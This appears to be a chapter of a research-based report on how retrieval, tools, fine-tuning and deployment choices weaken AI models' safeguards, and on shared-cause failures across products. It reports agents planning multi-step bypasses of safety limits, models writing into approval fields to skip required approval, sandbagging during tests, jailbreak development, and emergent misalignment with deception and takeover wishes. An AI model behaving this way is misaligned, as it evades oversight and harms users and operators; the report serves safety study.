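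Retrieval can also make a model answer questions that it would otherwise refuse. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Eight models gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. The rate for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and its unsafe answers spread from seven of 16 risk categories to all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed very safe in both conditions.

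Most of the unsafe answers came from safe paragraphs. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs found by the search contained a harmful answer, but Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of questions when the paragraphs were safe. Out of 10,000 questions, that makes about 750 unsafe answers from safe paragraphs and 170 from unsafe ones. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning an account of how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding them. Sometimes it added knowledge of its own, although it had been told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources looks unlike the requests that models learn to refuse in safety training.

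Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this more carefully by choosing the documents themselves. They asked harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain it, and with unrelated documents. Every model was least safe when a document contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. One gave them slightly more often, and another, Qwen 2.5 7B, became clearly less safe. Unrelated documents produced the safest results, so longer text alone did not weaken the safeguards.

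This makes the Bloomberg result less general. Safe documents can lead a model to give harmful answers, but how often depends heavily on the model. The two studies also used different models and different ways of deciding which documents were safe. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed it was, so some of their "safe" paragraphs may have contained useful details that one judge missed.

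Models were safest when given unrelated documents, but they often declined because the documents didn't contain the answer, with no mention of the request being harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count this separately from a refusal on safety grounds. The difference would matter to an integrator, because a product that passes its tests for this reason could start giving harmful answers once a customer adds new documents.

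Testing without the documents can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. An and colleagues used software to find jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3 8B without retrieval, but most of them failed once retrieval was on. Prompts they developed with retrieval on worked better, so the first set failed partly because it had been developed without retrieval.

### Filters built for other subjects

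Ready-made guardrails mostly screen for general dangers such as violence, hate speech and crime. A bank also has to worry about leaks of confidential information, market abuse and investment advice that breaks the rules. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), another Bloomberg study, tested four such guardrails on finance material from exercises in which testers tried to make question-answering products misbehave. The material included 10,400 inputs, of which 5,898 were unsafe under the researchers' own list of risks for financial firms.

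With their default settings, the guardrails caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs and between 1% and 12% of the unsafe outputs. None of them had been built for finance, and the list counted off-topic questions as unsafe, so the low scores partly reflect how the list defined "unsafe". But the guardrails also did poorly on familiar dangers such as violence and weapons. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34 on this category, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Its developers had reported 0.94 on their own test.

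The researchers then added the financial risks to the guardrails' instructions. ShieldGemma, a guardrail from Google, now caught 35% of unsafe inputs instead of 10%, but it also flagged 32.8% of ordinary business questions. At these rates, if a firm received 10,000 questions a day and ten were unsafe, ShieldGemma with the longer instructions would catch three or four of the ten and raise nearly 3,300 false alarms. Llama Guard 3 with its default settings would catch about two and raise 20 false alarms. Staff would soon switch ShieldGemma off because of the false alarms, and neither guardrail is much use as the only protection.

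The products did better than their filters. Only 772 of the 7,340 outputs were unsafe, although more than half the inputs were. Some attempts produced no output because the products' own guardrails blocked them or something broke. Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that a firm needs several layers of safeguards suited to its work. In a product that gives overviews of companies, they would allow a question about a firm's history of child labour, perhaps with a disclaimer on the answer, but block one seeking confidential information. A general filter could easily block the first question and allow the second.

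Adding a layer helps only if it catches something the others miss. Two filters that each miss half of the unsafe questions together miss a quarter if their mistakes are independent, but still half if they miss the same ones. None of the guardrails, with either set of instructions, caught a question about keeping breaches of environmental and social standards out of a quarterly report, so stacking all four would not have caught it either.

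Newer general guardrails have not solved the problem. *SafePro* (2026) tested two of them on unsafe instructions for AI agents doing professional work. One, from OpenAI, used a policy written for the test and correctly identified 50.5% of the instructions. The other used its own fixed categories and correctly identified 10.9%. The comparison doesn't show how much the policy helped, because the underlying models also differed.

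Training a filter for its subject works better than relying on a general model. *FinGuard* (2026) reports that its guardrail for finance, based on a model with 8 billion parameters, outscored a general model with 397 billion in all five financial categories it compares. FinGuard scored 96 to the general model's 78 on data security, and 89 to 81 on money laundering. It also did slightly better on general safety than the model it was built on. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a guardrail covering finance, healthcare and law.

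A model with a specialised filter still needs a general one. The best general filter in the FinGuard comparison scored about 87 on general unsafe questions, against FinGuard's 81. A bank that replaced the general filter with FinGuard would be better protected against money laundering but less protected against other unsafe questions. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes software that sends each input to the filter best suited to it. This would let the bank use both, as long as the software sorts the inputs correctly.

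### From refusing to acting

Developers test refusals mostly in conversation, but an integrator may give the same model access to payments or patient records. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over to tool use. They gave five open models matching requests with and without tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. The tools could, for example, retrieve a patient's record, transfer money or change a grade. Software checked each use of a tool against a list of 20 forbidden actions, including asking for protected data and acting without a required approval.

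In conversation, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. The researchers then looked at what each model did with tools on the requests it had refused. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of these refused requests led to a forbidden action. The table shows how this share varied with the system prompt.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety reminders | Prompt encouraging tool use |
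|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders lowered the share in every model, but they nearly solved the problem for Gemma and had almost no effect on Mistral. Compared with the neutral prompt, encouraging tool use roughly doubled the share for Mistral and Command R but slightly lowered it for the other three models. An integrator who switches models therefore can't assume that a prompt that made the old model safer will do the same for the new one.

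Part of Command R's apparent safety came from a tendency not to use tools at all. It used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every time it did, the action was forbidden. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama. An integrator would probably try to remove that tendency to make the product more useful.

The two versions of a request had the same purpose, but the version with tools named the tool to use, and this more direct phrasing may explain some of the gap. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) controlled the wording better and tested larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used harmful questions about pictures, and the tools only helped the model examine a picture, for example by zooming in or reading text, so the harm was still in the written answer.

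All 11 models refused harmful questions less often when they had tools, and the share they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo, a model with downloadable weights. These increases are much smaller than the shares in the table, but the two studies measured different things. Takehi and colleagues counted failures among all harmful questions, while Gupta and colleagues counted forbidden actions only among requests that the model had already refused once.

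Takehi and colleagues tested whether the tools' results caused the failures by replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rate hardly changed. But failures were more common when a model used tools more often, which fits the idea that the original request gets buried under later material. Repeating the request just before the final answer reduced the failures somewhat. An integrator can do that in a few lines of code, without the developer's help.

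Tools may also lead a model to look for ways around safety limits. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that made multi-step plans to bypass such limits, including models that had followed the rules when they could only write text.

### Permissions, narrow tasks and review

Most of these experiments tested a model with one added part and few of the other protections a careful integrator would use. They show what can go wrong if the integrator relies on the model's own safeguards. In a finished product, the integrator can also restrict what the model is able to do.

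*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues for putting these restrictions outside the model. As with phishing emails, the text a model reads may not show whether a request is harmful. For example, it may not show whether the user authorised a payment. Training the model to refuse dangerous-looking text therefore doesn't address this problem. The paper recommends giving a program only the access its task requires, known as least privilege, and having separate software enforce this limit for every action.

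The paper goes further, claiming that training cannot make a model's actions safe. That is too strong as practical advice, since even a few reminders in the system prompt cut Gemma's forbidden actions from 25% to 3%. But the same reminders barely affected Mistral, whereas neither model can use a permission it hasn't been given.

The software has to look up the approval in a record that the model can't edit. In some of the forbidden actions in Gupta and colleagues' study, the model filled in the approval field with words to the effect that it was skipping approval. A system that only checks whether the field is empty would have let these requests through.

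Permissions don't help when an authorised action has the wrong content. The assistant has to be able to write a dose in a letter, so it can also write the wrong one. Narrowing the task helps, because an assistant that copies doses from the current prescription, and leaves a gap when it can't find one, has fewer chances to make something up than one that answers any question about medicines. The drawback is that doctors have to fill the gaps.

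Whether the additions lower risk overall depends on how they combine. In the earlier example, doctors missed five of the 50 errors a month in the clinic's letters. Suppose retrieving the patient's current medicines halves the errors to 25. If the integrator also lets the assistant update the record directly, and doctors then catch only 60% of errors because they no longer read everything first, ten get through, twice as many as before. If a doctor has to approve each update and still catches 90%, two or three get through, about half the original number.

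## Can a developer's tests cover what others later do to the model?

A developer tests its model before anybody builds a clinic assistant or a talking toy on it. Those tests would also cover the later products if they set an upper limit on what can go wrong. On this reasoning, if skilled, well-equipped testers can't get a model to help with a cyberattack, a customer or criminal who gets hold of it later won't manage it either. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that much of AI governance relies on developers finding and reducing dangers before release.

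The argument that a developer's tests cover what others later do to the model needs three premises. Testers must bring out at least as much capability as any later user will. Later changes must add little capability. And if the model can do something dangerous but refuses to, its refusals must survive those changes. A developer that says its model is too weak to be dangerous relies on the first two premises, while one that says its model is strong but well behaved relies on the third.

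Even if all three held, the limit would apply mainly to dangerous capabilities. It would be little help in estimating the rate of ordinary errors, such as a wrong dose in a letter, because that rate depends on documents and users that the developer never sees.

### How hard testers try

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full abilities. If they try too little, a dangerous model can look harmless. In an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues set a standard for testing models with systemic risk. Under this standard, testers should use the best current methods, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or further training, and guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability during a test.

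At a minimum, the appendix requires testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and to reflect its expected use, for example by giving it tools like those it will have in real products. According to another part, testers should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. The appendix suggests that 20 business days or more is suitable for most tests, but someone misusing the model may have much longer.

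The requirement about expected use covers products that the developer plans or is considering. It also covers products already built on similar models, but only if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. Because unknown products fall outside the requirement, developers have less incentive to ask customers what they are making. Four of the five AI companies in the toy investigation didn't ask when the researchers signed up.

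CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary but the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks is mandatory. The European Commission began enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

It is hard for a developer's tests to match a misuser's effort, partly because a misuser can pay for more attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the methods that eight developers report with the Code's standard. One reported method, used in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is pass@5, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. As with repeated attempts to get past a refusal, more attempts make a success more likely. A model that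 succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has about a 5% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but over 99% in 500. The extra attempts help only someone who can tell which one worked. That is often easy with an attack on software, because the attacker can run it, and much harder with instructions for growing a pathogen.

### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements that don't come from a better base model, and they distinguish three kinds. Inference gains come from using more computation when the model answers. Systems gains come from what people build around or add to the finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, narrow fine-tuning, or software that coordinates several copies of it. Asset gains come from combining the model with something the developer doesn't have,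 such as classified data or military hardware.

They give two examples of inference gains. Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers used a technique that spends more computation on each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

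Big Sleep is an example of systems gains. Google connected a language model to tools including a code browser and a debugger, and the result was the first agent based on a language model to find a previously unknown vulnerability in real software. Outside groups have since built systems for the same kind of work. In autumn 2025, a group sponsored by the Chinese state built complex software around Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out cyberattacks. Such software costs little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a recipe once it is published.

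Asset gains are the hardest to measure because the people who hold the assets rarely let others test with them. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation would have. That gives some idea of how large the gains can be, but it doesn't show how much a government laboratory would gain from its own secret data.

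These striking cases don't show how much a typical product adds. Goemans and colleagues accept that most products built on leading models don't extend what AI can do. They also discuss the objection that the base model still sets the limit, since many of the best-known gains, including Big Sleep's, came from systems built on models at or near the frontier. They answer that even if the limit stays where it is, more people can reach it as good surrounding software spreads.

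The objection is stronger for some developers than for others. If a company's model is far too weak to plan a cyberattack, better software around it probably won't change that. But if the model is only slightly too weak, a few extra tools may make it capable of planning one. Developers of second-rank models have a further problem, because extra computation may lift those models to the level at which the leading developers decided their own models needed strong safeguards.

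A developer can prepare for some of this by testing with software that is popular at the time and estimating the effect of more computation, which follows fairly regular trends. But it can't test with software that doesn't exist yet, and it usually can't test with a customer's confidential data. Goemans and colleagues also expect new difficulties from models that control robots and models that keep learning after release. They report that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. A test can answer that question, but only for those resources and that period.

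### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to make a set of example answers more likely. A business that wants a better booking assistant will collect requests and helpful replies, and few or none of its examples will be refusals. The training includes no instruction to help criminals, but it repeatedly rewards the model for starting to help straight away.

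Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* presents that work to policymakers. The models Qi's team tested are long out of date, but researchers have since found the same effect in many newer ones.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight publicly downloadable models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. Three datasets contained general instructions and answers, including one about programming. Another contained school maths problems, and the last contained medical exam questions. Each version trained on only 1,600 examples. The researchers then gave each version 288 harmful requests and measured how many it complied with.

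In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows five of the models. Each had 15 versions trained with a low-compute method that leaves most of the weights unchanged.

| Model | Harmful requests complied with before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, in versions that rose by at least 10 points | Number of such versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 9 of 15 |
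| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 9 of 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 4 of 15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 10 of 15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 9 of 15 |

The kind of data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models trained on it, while maths problems and medical questions mostly did not weaken them. For example, Llama refused to explain how to rob a bank and still refused after training on maths, but began to set out a plan after training on Alpaca. The one clear exception was OLMo, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the same maths problems.

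Chance also affected the results. Cao and colleagues repeated each combination of model and data three times with different random starting points, and the results typically differed by 5 points but sometimes by as much as 26. An integrator can therefore use the same model and data twice and get one model that passes a safety test and another that fails it.

The researchers also tested whether refusals weakened because the model no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to make this distinction from the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the request, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly, even in versions that complied with most harmful requests.

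The difference appeared slightly later, at the last point before the model starts its answer, where the activity for harmful requests had moved towards the activity for harmless ones. Measured relative to the spread of the probe's scores, the gap between the two had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in the versions with clearly weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the other versions. The more the gap shrank, the more harmful requests a version complied with. So the model still contains the information that a request is harmful, but that information leads to a refusal less often. This is encouraging for repair, since the model doesn't need to relearn what is harmful. But a probe can only show that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

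### Fine-tuned models in real fields

A company's own data can do more damage than exam questions. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on 5,000 real message pairs from customer support for bookings. Their average rate of strong refusals on a set of harmful requests fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information, so companies have a safety reason as well as a privacy reason to remove it.

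Results for medical models vary widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine. On high-risk medical questions, the main measure of unsafe behaviour was 1.6 for the original model and 61.2 for UltraMedical. Another medical version of the same Llama model scored 4.8. The developer's test of the original model would have roughly predicted this version's score but greatly underestimated UltraMedical's.

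UltraMedical did better when the task was to control a robot that looks after patients. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found it consistently safer than its base model, but three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than theirs. A clinic can't tell much about a model's safety from the label "medically fine-tuned", or even from a good safety result in a different medical task.

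Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at the medical work itself. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B did worse than the original on every safety-related measure. The researchers gave both models 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details. The original made biased judgements in six pairs and the fine-tuned version in 13. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the other results.

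Averages hide most of this variation. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9% across five families of models. In *NeST* (2026), the average rate for ten fine-tuned models rose from 44.5% to 53.8%, but the rate for a version of Phi-4-mini trained on Chinese reasoning and science rose from 25.7% to 58.0%. A developer that allowed for a rise of 10 points would have covered both averages but underestimated the rise for this model by more than 20 points.

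Both projects also offer repairs. SafeGene's method brought the average down to 28.4%, below its starting level, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task. NeST adjusted a small group of the model's internal units and cut the average to 0.8%. So an integrator may be able to undo the damage, but it first has to find it by testing the model again after fine-tuning.

That test may not give a clear answer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could noticeably change the safety results. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably.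 It also showed that the choice of benchmark or judge can change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning did harm.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, the broadest comparison, covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. It found that harmless fine-tuning often made a model safer on one test and less safe on another. Adaptation can weaken a model's refusals but doesn't always, and a test of the original model can't show whether it will.

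People also deliberately remove safeguards from models, and thousands of downloadable models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively or expressed a wish to take over the world. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

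The problem seems to arise because the model learns to hand over bad code without a good reason, not from the flawed code alone. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. In models that did develop it, later researchers found features that they call a "misaligned persona". The activity of these features predicts the harmful behaviour, and changing it changes the behaviour. This suggests that the training strengthens a general tendency to act like a malicious character, which then appears in other subjects.

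The original result made the effect look more common than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known misalignment rate, 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete 240 unfinished sentences, none of which invited a harmful answer. For each model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, to exclude the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. In one sentence, someone the speaker had trusted betrayed them. The DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker threatened the person with a gun and then shot them.

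The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of 12 downloadable models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of two training runs. Three more showed it in one run. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect, with a correlation of 0.67. A developer that tests fine-tuning on a small version of its model could therefore miss a problem that appears only in the large one.

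Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight of 40 training steps and showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. This is useful to an integrator that saves copies of the model during training and tests each one. GPT-4o's customers couldn't do that, but much gentler training reduced the misalignment by about three quarters.

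The remedies may hide some of the problem. Under hostile prompts, the version of Qwen3-235B whose training was stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several other remedies that suppress the behaviour without removing it. In one study, three remedies made misalignment less frequent, but certain contexts, including harmless prompts, could still trigger it. An integrator that checks a repaired model only with ordinary questions could easily miss the remaining misalignment.

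A single misalignment rate can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with the same overall rate could be misaligned in quite different ways. For a company choosing between two fine-tuned models, it matters whether a model gives customers dangerous advice or deceives the company's own staff.

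Emergent misalignment is a smaller everyday risk than weakened refusals. Few companies set out to train a model on bad code, and most of the downloadable models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested never showed the effect consistently. But a software firm could cause it by accident if it trained a model on years of its own code without checking for security flaws. The developer's tests of the original model would not detect the problem, because the behaviour appears only after fine-tuning.

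### Hosted and downloadable models

If a test turns out to be wrong, the consequences depend on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers send requests to those computers. Anyone can copy and run the weights of a downloadable, or open-weight, model.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Outsiders noticed this after release, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. The company couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. It could have stopped offering the model, but existing copies would have kept working.

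| | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing misuse | The host can monitor requests and check who its customers are | Nobody can monitor all the copies |
| Outside filters | The host can keep them switched on | Anyone who runs the model can switch them off |
| Fine-tuning | The host can refuse it, limit it or test the result | Anyone with the equipment can do it unseen |
| Correcting a fault | The developer can replace or withdraw the model | The developer can publish a new version, but can't recall the old one |

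The table makes hosted models look safer than they sometimes are. If a cloud company runs the model in accounts that the developer can't access, as AWS does, only the cloud company may be able to see misuse. Many hosts also let customers fine-tune models, which Stanford HAI's brief argues brings a hosted model's risks close to those of a downloadable one. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals just as much on a host's computers, but the host can still test the fine-tuned model, filter its outputs and shut it down.

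Downloadable models have their own safety benefits. Outsiders can examine them closely, and much of the research on fine-tuning in this section would have been impossible without them. A clinic can also keep patients' data on its own computers and keep using a version it has tested, without the risk that a supplier will change it.

A developer can't correct a downloadable model after release, so it has more reason to make sure the model is safe beforehand. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* reports that some experts at a 2024 workshop, which drew people from companies, universities and civil society, suggested holding such models to a higher standard than hosted ones. One way to test a model more strictly is to fine-tune it for harmful behaviour before release and see how harmful it becomes.

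Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which developers filtered the original training data and substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. Filtering out whole areas of science seems to withstand later fine-tuning better than training a model to refuse does. But one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective, and it is a poor fit for skills with both good and bad uses, such as finding flaws in software.

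### Margins, modified versions and repeated tests

A developer's test is more reliable when it finds a danger than when it finds none. If testers got a model to plan a cyberattack, a later user with similar skill and equipment probably can too. If the testers failed, the result applies only to the methods they tried, the version they tested and the resources they had. Developers can still use such a result, as long as they allow for the fact that any of these may change.

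A developer can allow for some later changes by leaving a safety margin. The Code requires one, and Samwald and colleagues say that it should take account of tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, later improvements in capability and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its testers reach 30%. If better software and more computation later add 10 points, the model is still below the limit, but a gain of 25 points would take it to 55%. A developer that expects gains of up to 25 points should therefore strengthen its safeguards once a test score reaches 25%, which this model has already passed.

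The Code requires an appropriate margin but gives no number. Setting one would require better measurements of non-model gains than anyone has published. A margin also works better for capability than for refusals. Capability usually rises by an amount that a developer can at least try to estimate, whereas Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from below 1% to more than half after a small amount of harmless training. If a downloadable model could do great harm, it is prudent to assume that some copies will not refuse any request.

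Developers can also test modified versions directly. The Code calls for developers to check whether safeguards withstand deliberate fine-tuning, and to choose safeguards that suit how they release the model. The research on harmless data suggests that these tests should also cover ordinary business uses, with several kinds of data and several runs of each. Even then, the tests would show only the range of results to expect, so whoever fine-tunes the model for a clinic or a bank still has to test that particular version, regardless of who is legally responsible for it.

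The last way is to repeat the assessment. Under the Code, developers run quick tests at points they set in advance, such as when there is a change in who can use the model or how much computation it can use. They run a full assessment before release and after certain later changes. They must also monitor the model after release, for example by watching public forums and software repositories. Goemans and colleagues suggest also watching public rankings of AI agents, because a sudden jump by an old model may mean somebody has found a better way to use it.

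The Code also requires the developer to tell the EU's AI Office how it expects others to use the model and build it into systems, and under what foreseeable conditions its case for release would no longer hold. If new software later doubles the model's score on hacking tasks, the developer can check the result against these written assumptions to see whether its earlier conclusion still holds.

What a developer can do next depends on how it released the model. A developer that hosts its model can add a filter, limit access or withdraw the model. If the weights are already public, it can warn users and hold back the next version, but it can't undo the release. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend releasing open-weight models in stages, starting with limited access, so that the developer can discover unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

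## How can one flaw in a model reach many products at once?

Suppose 100 companies each sell an AI product, and each product has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given month. If the products fail for unrelated reasons, there is an average of one failure a month. If they all use the same model and fail only when it does, the average is the same, but years pass without a failure and then all 100 products fail at once. This is called a shared-cause failure, because the products fail together when a component they all depend on fails.

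| | Unrelated causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a month | 1 | 1 |
| Months without any failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more products fail in the same month | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| How often one company's product fails | About once in 100 months | About once in 100 months |

The figure of 1 in 13 million is the sum of the probabilities of exactly *k* failures, C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), for every *k* from 10 to 100. No single deployer can tell the two situations apart, because each clinic sees only its own assistant, which fails about once every eight years in both (last row).

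The earlier formula for expected harms also gives the same result for both, because it calculates averages. The difference matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. If one clinic's assistant stops working, its doctors can write letters by hand and a neighbouring clinic can take some patients, but no neighbour will have time to spare if every clinic in the region loses its assistant on the same day. A backup is also less useful if it shares faults with the product it replaces. If two products each fail one month in 100, both will fail in the same month once in 10,000 months if their faults are unrelated, but once in 100 if they share all their faults.

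Most real products lie in between, with some faults of their own and some from the model. Even a few shared faults account for most of the risk of a mass failure. If only a tenth of each product's 1% monthly chance of failure comes from the shared model, all 100 products fail together in one month out of 1,000. That is about 13,000 times as likely as ten or more failing by coincidence.

### How many organisations depend on the same few

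The map by Cen and colleagues gives some idea of how much the real chain depends on shared suppliers. They started with 36 developers of foundation models and searched the web for news of their deals, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. When they reviewed 50 relationships by hand, they confirmed 45 in full, found one with the wrong status and could not verify the other four. After they dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, the map had 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links.

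Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. If we count only the supply of goods and services, more than 850 organisations lie within two steps downstream of OpenAI, and more than 920 within two steps of Anthropic. The best-connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of all links. The part of the map that covers models contains 1,204 companies, but its links are as concentrated as if about 28 companies held equal shares of them. For chips and computing power, the equivalent is 18 companies out of 740.

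To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues sorted the network into communities of organisations that deal mostly with one another, then counted how many organisations in other communities each organisation was linked to. In model supply, OpenAI was linked to 213, Google to 177 and Anthropic to 168. In computing, Nvidia was linked to 165 and the next company, AMD, to 48. A failure at one of these companies could therefore spread to parts of the industry that otherwise have little to do with each other.

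Some of the dependence is hard for a customer to see. According to the map's records, IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, and ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A bank that buys from two suppliers to spread its risk may end up using the same model from both.

The map counts relationships in public documents, so it gives a link to a bank with ten million customers the same weight as a link to a start-up. It leaves out private deals and most sources that aren't in English, and about 80% of its links rest on a single document. Model developers were bound to look central because the search began with them. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share held by the best-connected 10% has grown since late 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which normally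 indicates less concentration. The map shows convincingly that many organisations depend on a few, but we can't tell from it what share of their failures would happen together.

### Errors that come with the model

A flaw spreads most simply when every product built on a model inherits its mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 forecasting questions and found that the errors of two agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation ranged from 0.59 for agents built on Llama to 0.83 for those built on Mistral.

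A standard formula turns this correlation, *ρ*, into the number of independent forecasters that *N* agents are worth:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent agents (10 / 7.12). A simulated market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent alone. A clinic that buys a second product to check the first one's letters therefore gains less if both use the same model.

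Products that share a model don't fail in exactly the same way, because integrators give it different instructions, documents and filters. Most of the jailbreaks that An and colleagues developed against a bare model stopped working once retrieval was on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found a similar limit in code written with AI assistants. Programmers left style to the model and converged on its defaults, but they chose their overall approaches to a problem themselves, and those stayed diverse.

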